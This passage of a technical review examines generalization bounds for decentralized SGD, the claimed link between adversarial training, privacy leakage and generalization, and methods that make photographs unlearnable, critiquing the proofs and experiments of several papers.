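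The paper calls its bounds "non-vacuous" even when $\lambda$ is close to 1. In context, this means they stay finite as $\lambda$ approaches 1, while a 2021 bound by Sun and co-authors goes to infinity because it contains $1/(1-\lambda)$. Without the constants, it is impossible to tell whether the new bounds are below the largest possible gap.

The theorem does give a ranking of networks. Ignoring constants, the spectral gap for 64 machines is 1 for a fully connected network, 1/6 for an exponential one (where each machine links to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away), 1/384 for a grid and 1/4096 for a ring. The bound on the generalization gap rises in the same order, from lowest for the fully connected network to highest for the ring. The authors' intuition is that a well-connected machine gathers more information from its neighbours and so has indirect access to more data.

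Zhu and colleagues tested the ranking by training VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with 32 and 64 machines, and measured validation loss minus training loss. On the larger networks, the fully connected and exponential designs had about the same gap, the grid had a larger one and the ring had the largest. The differences grew with the number of machines and were bigger for VGG-11. Early in training, however, the fully connected network had the largest gap, contrary to the prediction. They suggest that it was learning faster. If so, the measured gap depends on training speed as well as the network's shape. The effect of the number of machines is harder to isolate than the effect of shape, because doubling the machines also doubled the total batch size and, by design, raised the learning rate.

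### Does a sparse network generalize worse?

Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*, proved bounds in which the network plays no part. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, they show that each machine's own model has an average generalization gap of at most

$$\frac{2L^2\,(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T)}{N},$$

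where $L$ is an upper limit on the length of the gradient and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Ordinary SGD on the same $N$ examples has exactly this bound. With $L=1$ and 10,000 steps of length 0.01 on 50,000 examples, it comes to 0.004. It holds even if the machines have no links at all.

The proof follows the replaced example through the network. One machine holds the example and draws it with probability $1/n$ at each step. Each draw moves that machine's parameters at most $2\eta_t L$ further from those in the other run. Averaging then spreads this difference to the neighbours, but the total doesn't grow because the weights in each column of $P$ sum to 1. Le Bars and colleagues think earlier proofs went wrong by trying to control the disagreement between machines, which matters for reaching a low training loss but not for stability.

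The result requires a learning rate of at most $2/\beta$ times the smallest weight that any machine gives to itself, where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change. On a fully connected network of 64 machines, that weight is 1/64, so the largest permitted learning rate is 64 times smaller than for ordinary SGD. Le Bars and colleagues consider this restriction mild, because proofs that training converges usually require small learning rates anyway.

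Deep networks have non-convex losses. For these the paper proves a bound that is again independent of the network and falls to zero as $n$ grows, but it requires a learning rate that shrinks at least as fast as $c/(t+1)$. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}}{n\,m^{1/(\beta c+1)}}.$$

If $\beta c$ is large, as it may be for a real network, this bound is close to $T/n$ and is not very informative once each machine has gone through its data a few times.

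Le Bars and colleagues describe the 2022 work as covering smooth, convex losses, whereas Zhu and colleagues present their theorem as covering non-convex, non-smooth ones. Le Bars and colleagues expect their own conclusion to hold under these weaker assumptions but leave the proof to later research. In the current online version of the 2022 paper, Zhu and colleagues thank Le Bars and Xiaolin Hu for pointing out issues in Lemma 3, the step that leads from stability to the generalization gap, and say they have addressed them. Without a sound Lemma 3, the theorem would limit how far the weights move but would guarantee nothing about unseen data.

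For convex losses, Le Bars and colleagues suggest that a sparse network can help generalization. A refined version of their bound contains a constant that is 0 for machines without links and 1 for a fully connected network. In their experiments with little noise in the gradients, the unlinked machines had the smallest generalization gap. With more noise, how the machines were linked mattered less.

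This is less surprising than it sounds, because Le Bars and colleagues measure each model's gap against the training data of all the machines. An isolated machine has never seen the other machines' examples, so those examples act as a test set. If one of 64 machines has a model that misclassifies 2% of its own training photographs and 34% of new ones, the gap is 32 percentage points on its own data but averages only half a point on the pooled training data, even though the model is still wrong on a third of new photographs. Le Bars and colleagues add that only a connected network can reduce the training loss on all the data.

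In May 2026 Wang and colleagues disputed parts of this comparison. Two of them, Tao Sun and Dongsheng Li, had co-written the 2021 bound that Le Bars and his co-authors criticised. Wang and colleagues reasonably object that machines without communication aren't a fair case of decentralized learning. They are wrong, though, to argue that the constant for a fully connected network should be 0 and not 1, which would make the refined bound contradict the experiments. The constant is the sum of the changes from each power of the weight matrix to the next, starting from the zeroth power, which stands for no averaging. The change from no averaging to complete averaging has size 1, and all later changes are 0.

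Their own bound includes a network term proportional to $\eta^2T/(1-\lambda)$. They choose $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ and report a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. That rate doesn't follow, because at this learning rate the network term is proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)$ however much data there is. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has the same kind of network term and extends the theory to machines whose successive examples depend on one another.

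Upper bounds can disagree like this without either being false. If the true gap is 0.003, then upper bounds of 0.004 and 0.9 are both correct, and the larger one may depend on the network only because of how it was proved. A larger upper bound therefore does not imply a larger gap. Proving that sparse networks widen the gap would require a lower bound showing that, on some learning problem, a ring must have a larger gap than a fully connected network.

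The tests by Zhu and colleagues are fair evidence that ring networks had larger generalization gaps for two image classifiers under one training recipe. The bound of Le Bars and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since the gap can vary with the network's shape while staying below a limit that doesn't depend on it. A better test would compare networks at equal training loss, to separate the effect of shape from that of learning speed, and would report the error on new data as well as the gap. A model with a small gap is of little use to a hospital if it is wrong on training and new patients alike.

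### Flat minima

The group's next paper on the subject, *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent* (Zhu, He, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a possible benefit in the differences between the machines' parameters. It compared decentralized SGD with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for parameters where the loss is low and stays low nearby. The original SAM minimizes the worst loss within a short distance, while the average-direction version minimizes the average loss over small random shifts.

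The connection appears when one averages the update rule over all machines. The weights $P_{kl}$ cancel, and the consensus model $\bar w$ moves by

$$\bar w^{(t+1)}=\bar w^{(t)}-\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m\nabla l\left(w_k^{(t)};z_k^{(t)}\right).$$

The machines calculate these gradients at their own scattered copies and not at $\bar w$. If the copies scatter around $\bar w$ like a Gaussian cloud with covariance $\Xi$, the average gradient is roughly that of

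$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\Xi)}\left[\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\bar w+\xi)\right]\approx\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\bar w)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Xi),$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix of the training loss. Decentralized SGD thus penalises sharp curvature although nobody has added a penalty. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalize better, since a slight difference between the training loss and the expected loss then does less damage.

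A sparser network leaves the copies more scattered, which strengthens the penalty but slows training. The authors also prove that the effect doesn't weaken as the total batch size grows, so they expect decentralized SGD to have an advantage over centralized SGD when batches are very large. The 2022 paper had instead recommended keeping the copies close together, especially early in training. Both effects may be real, and which is larger probably depends on the batch size and the network. The equivalence shows what decentralized SGD approximately minimizes, but not how much a flatter minimum lowers the expected risk.

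## Adversarial robustness: what it may cost in privacy and generalization

Engineers usually make a network resist altered inputs through adversarial training. They train it on the small alteration of each example that most increases its error, rather than on the original. By 2020 several studies had suggested that this weakens privacy and generalization. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) tries to prove this using the link between privacy and generalization described above. The paper comes from the University of Sydney and does not list JD as an affiliation.

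### Training on the worst alteration

Let $m_i$ be the loss on the worst permitted alteration of training image $x_i$. Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average of these losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{m_1(\theta)+\dots+m_N(\theta)}{N},\qquad m_i(\theta)=\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\,l(h_\theta(x_i+v),y_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the image's label, $v$ is the alteration, and $\rho$ is the attack radius, which limits the size of $v$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any colour value, a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

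Nobody has a formula for the inner maximum in a deep network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has left the permitted radius, and repeats. He and colleagues used eight PGD steps per image. In one of their settings, adversarial training took about 53 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for ordinary training.

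### Larger gradients, weaker privacy

He and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that would fit into a privacy theorem. At step $t$ of adversarial training, let $L_t^{A}$ be the length of the largest loss gradient that any single example could produce. Let $L_t^{O}$ be the same quantity at step $t$ of an ordinary training run. Their robustified intensity is the ratio

$$I_t=\frac{L_t^{A}}{L_t^{O}}.$$

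$I_t$ is usually above 1. For a whole run of $T$ steps, the paper uses the fourth root of the average of $I_t^4$ to simplify the proof. It estimates the largest gradient from the largest one in a batch, because searching all possible images is impossible.

Privacy needs randomness, and the proof finds it in the random choice of batches. He and colleagues assume that the batch gradient scatters around the gradient of the full training set in a Laplacian distribution of scale $b$, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Replacing one of $N$ examples moves the full gradient by at most $2L_t^A/N$. Under the Laplacian assumption, such a shift changes the likelihood of any batch gradient by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon_t}$, where

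$$\epsilon_t=\frac{2L_t^{A}}{Nb}=\frac{2L_t^{O}}{Nb}\,I_t.$$

The composition theorem then adds up the steps. Leaving out a smaller term, the whole run is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{2L^{O}I}{Nb}\sqrt{2T\ln\frac{N}{\delta'}},\qquad \delta=\frac{\delta'}{N},$$

where $L^{O}$ and $I$ are the fourth-power averages over the run and the analyst chooses $\delta'$. If adversarial training triples the largest gradient, $\epsilon$ triples too. Training four times as long doubles it. He and colleagues say that $\delta$ also rises with the intensity, but the intensity does not appear in their formula for $\delta$.

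The comparison with ordinary training is valid only if $b$ is the same in both. Larger gradients may well scatter more widely, and if adversarial training tripled both $L^A$ and $b$, $\epsilon$ would not change. The group's 2019 paper on batch size had assumed Gaussian noise. Here, He and colleagues assume Laplacian noise and support this with histograms of 10 million noise values each. But the histograms come from ordinary training, and He and colleagues rescaled the values to a standard deviation of 1, so they show the shape of the noise but not its scale.

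A hospital also could not offer this $\epsilon$ to its patients as a guarantee. Methods that provide differential privacy deliberately add noise of a known size, whereas this theorem relies on the noise already present and assumes that it has a convenient distribution. A patient with a very unusual record might produce a gradient that no other record could, and an observer of that training step could then recognise the record.

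The theorem has a further weakness, which a short calculation brings out. Laplacian noise of the kind used in the proof has an average length of $db$ in a network with $d$ parameters. The real noise is the difference between two averages of gradients, none longer than $L_t^A$, so its length is at most $2L_t^A$. For the assumed noise to match the real noise in average length, $b$ can be at most $2L_t^A/d$, and therefore

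$$\epsilon_t\ge\frac dN.$$

With 10 million parameters and 50,000 images, $\epsilon_t$ is at least 200 for a single step, and even an $\epsilon$ of 3 gives weak privacy protection. He and colleagues present it as a strength that their result does not explicitly depend on the number of parameters, but it does depend on that number through $b$.

### From privacy to the generalization gap

He and colleagues put this $\epsilon$ into two generalization bounds. One is the privacy-based limit on the average gap given earlier. The other covers a single training set: for a loss between 0 and $M$, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, at most

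$$c\left(M(1-e^{-\epsilon}+\delta e^{-\epsilon})\ln N\,\ln\frac N\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{N}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. Both bounds rise with $\epsilon$ and hence with the intensity, and from this He and colleagues conclude that robustness and generalization trade off against each other.

That doesn't follow, since a higher upper limit doesn't imply a larger gap. The limit on the average gap also hardly rises at the values of $\epsilon$ just calculated. It is already almost exactly $M$, the largest possible gap, so it is vacuous.

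The paper also gives rates at which the bounds shrink as data are added, $\sqrt{\ln N}/N$ for the average gap and $1/\sqrt N$ for a single training set. Both rates assume that the number of training steps, $T$, stays fixed. In the experiments, 80,000 steps with batches of 128 amounted to about 205 passes over 50,000 images, but with 5 million images the same number of steps would make only two passes. Keeping the number of passes fixed instead makes $T$ grow in proportion to $N$, which weakens the first rate to $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$. A hundred times as much data then lowers the bound on the average gap about 8-fold instead of 84-fold. The second rate also weakens, by a power of $\ln N$.

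### What the experiments found

The case for a trade-off therefore rests on experiments. He and colleagues trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 11 radii from 0 to 10/255 for attacks measured by the largest change to any value, and 13 radii from 0 to 300/255 for attacks measured by Euclidean distance ($L_2$). The section on training settings and the file names in their code repository both give the length of training as 80,000 steps. One caption gives 800,000, but it also mentions 800 measurements taken 100 steps apart, which makes 80,000.

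The paper measures privacy with a membership inference attack. Given an image and its label, the attacker guesses that the image was in the training set if the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Random guessing would be right half the time. On both datasets and with both kinds of attack radius, the membership inference attack became more accurate as robustified intensity increased, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. The paper plots both results but doesn't give the values.

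These two findings overlap, because a wider generalization gap causes a privacy leak whatever happens to the gradients. Suppose a network gets 100% of its training images right and 80% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "training image" whenever the network is right will succeed 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two. In general, this attack's success rate is 50% plus half the generalization gap. Intensity also rose steadily with the attack radius, the only thing He and colleagues varied within each setting, so the plots can't show whether intensity predicts anything that the radius does not.

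The group's later paper *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) does give numbers for the loss of accuracy. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.7% to 89.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 76.3% to 64.5% for CIFAR-100.

Theorists disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and co-authors proved that it is for one artificial data distribution. Tian's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2025), reviews a reply that their proof uses a perturbation radius so large that altered examples of different classes overlap, whereas the radii used on real image datasets are usually too small for that. On this view, the loss is a side effect of adversarial training rather than a consequence of robustness itself.

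### Two kinds of privacy leak

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models* also reports that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to membership inference than undefended ones, and that more robust networks leaked more about which examples they were trained on. A defence with a provable guarantee of robustness did not increase this leakage, so the leakage may come from adversarial training more than from robustness itself. But that defence greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs, which makes it a poor alternative.

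More recent evidence comes from model inversion, in which an attacker with full access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that defences against model inversion made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Across the defences they studied, a linear fit between the two kinds of vulnerability explained 95% of the variation. They then reversed adversarial training to steer a network away from robust features, and the share of reconstructions that a separate network could identify as the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%.

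This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across radii, but the mechanism differs from the one He and colleagues propose, in which adversarial training makes a network depend more heavily on a few individual examples. Torp and colleagues trained a network on randomly permuted labels, which it could learn only by memorizing its training set. It got 99.6% of the labels right, but the reconstruction attack failed completely. In their account, a robust network leaks because it relies on features that people can see, which an attacker can turn back into a recognisable face. Differential privacy limits what one photograph reveals, but it does not prevent an attacker from learning what a person looks like from features common to hundreds of photographs.

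### Robust overfitting

The generalization gap discussed so far is measured on unaltered images. Adversarial training also has a robust generalization gap, which is the difference between the loss under attack on new images and on training images. This gap can be very large. In a CIFAR-10 run that Tian reproduces from earlier work, the error under attack ended near zero on the training set but at 51.4% on the test set. With ordinary training, the error on unaltered test images is about 4% when the training error is near zero. Accuracy under attack often starts to fall on test images partway through training while it is still rising on training images, which researchers call robust overfitting.

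Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, explain this with algorithmic stability and without assuming anything about the shape of gradient noise. For convex losses and small enough learning rates $\eta_t$, they prove that the average robust gap is at most

$$\left(2LL_x\rho+\frac{2L^2}{N}\right)(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T),$$

where $L$ limits the length of the gradient and $L_x$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. At $\rho=0$ this is the bound for ordinary SGD given earlier.

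The extra term comes from the examples that two training runs share. In ordinary convex training, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs' parameters further apart. In adversarial training, the worst alteration of the same image can differ between two networks with almost the same parameters, so their gradients may differ by up to $2L_x\rho$. These differences can add up over the steps, and more data doesn't remove them. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples, the ordinary term was 0.004. With $L_x=1$ and a radius of 8/255, the extra term is about 6.3.

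In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy under attack on test images fell faster at larger radii, which is consistent with the bound. They also proved a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of two training runs. Two networks can have distant parameters and nearly equal losses, so the lower bound doesn't prove that the robust gap must grow.

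Later bounds also depend on the radius. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, accounted for the data distribution and the network's starting point, but their bound still contains a term proportional to the radius that doesn't shrink with more data. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, proved a similar bound for decentralized training. In their small experiment, with ten machines holding ten artificial examples each, the measured robust gap grew with the radius and the number of steps. Fully connected machines had smaller gaps than isolated ones, whereas Le Bars and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary training with little gradient noise.

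*Does Order Matter (2026)* proves a lower bound on the robust gap for smooth models that overfit their unaltered training data. The bound is guaranteed to be positive when the radius is small enough, so it shows that overfitting can create a robust gap, but not that a larger radius widens the gap.

In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a penalty proportional to $\|w-u\|^2$, which ties the parameters $w$ to a slowly moving reference point $u$, and update the two in turn. Their stability bound for this method has no term that both depends on the radius and remains with unlimited data, and the method reduced robust overfitting in their experiments. Tian traces the problem to PGD, which usually keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so a tiny change in the network can flip the direction of the attack.

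The later theory therefore supports He and colleagues' observation that larger radii tend to go with larger gaps under standard adversarial training, but not their explanation of it. How much of this pattern is due to robustness itself, and how much to a flaw in the usual algorithm, is still an open question, though the 2024 result suggests that the algorithm is responsible for a good part of it.

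### Protecting photographs from adversarial training

At JD, the group studied privacy from the point of view of people whose data others collect. Fu, He, Li Shen and Tao all list JD Explore Academy as their affiliation on *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (ICLR 2022). The aim is to let people publish photographs that are useless for unauthorized training. Before publication, the owner adds noise too faint to notice, chosen so that a network trained on the photographs performs badly on new ones.

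An earlier method protected personal data, such as photographs, by adding noise that makes the training loss as small as possible, on the theory that a network learns almost nothing from an example with almost no loss. Adversarial training, which makes networks robust, also removes this protection because it searches for slightly altered versions of each photograph that have a high loss.

Fu and colleagues therefore choose noise that keeps the loss low even after the search. They train a network to generate it by solving

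$$\min_\theta\ \frac{q_1(\theta)+\dots+q_N(\theta)}{N},\qquad q_i(\theta)=\min_{\|p\|\le\rho_u}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho_a}\,l(f_\theta(x_i+p+v),y_i).$$

The innermost step finds the alteration $v$ that an adversarial trainer would use. The middle step finds protective noise $p$ that keeps the loss low despite that alteration, and the outer step updates the network. The protective radius $\rho_u$ must be larger than $\rho_a$, or the trainer's alteration could cancel the noise. Fu and colleagues also average over random transformations of the image, such as those that engineers routinely apply during training. Without this averaging, the protection disappears. In one CIFAR-10 test, accuracy was 48.2% with the averaging and 89.4% without it.

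The main results for ResNet-18, with a protective radius of 8/255 and adversarial training at 4/255, give these accuracies on unaltered test images:

| Training images | Unprotected | Earlier noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 63.4% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 66.6% | 63.4% | 41.7% |

The protection works, but it is easy to get around. Fu and colleagues generated the noise with a ResNet-18, and it barely affected a different architecture, DenseNet-121, which reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with protection and 83.3% without. The protection also fails when only some of the images carry it. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 images protected, a network trained on all of them reached 88.1%, while one trained only on the unprotected fifth reached 79.4%. Including the protected images therefore still raised accuracy by almost nine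 percentage points, although it gave no gain under weaker adversarial training, at 2/255. Someone who protects only their own photographs in a large collection of other people's is even less protected.

Later work has improved the method without removing its main limit. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the protection came only from the robustness of the network that generates the noise. Training the noise against random alterations was faster and gave better results. But according to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), both methods work only when the radius of adversarial training is less than half the protective radius. The main tests by Fu and colleagues stop at exactly half. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a network adversarially trained on images with a newer kind of noise still reached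 74.5% accuracy, which it describes as 21.5% below training on the original images.

Once a photograph is public, its owner can't change the noise, but an unauthorized trainer can still choose a larger radius, another architecture or a method invented years later. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization (2026)* points out that researchers haven't settled how to judge the protection's success. Fu and colleagues use low test accuracy, which shows that a network has learned little of use about new images. The network may still have memorized the protected images, so low test accuracy doesn't guarantee differential privacy. Their paper has no theorem about how well the protection works and leaves its theoretical foundations to future research.
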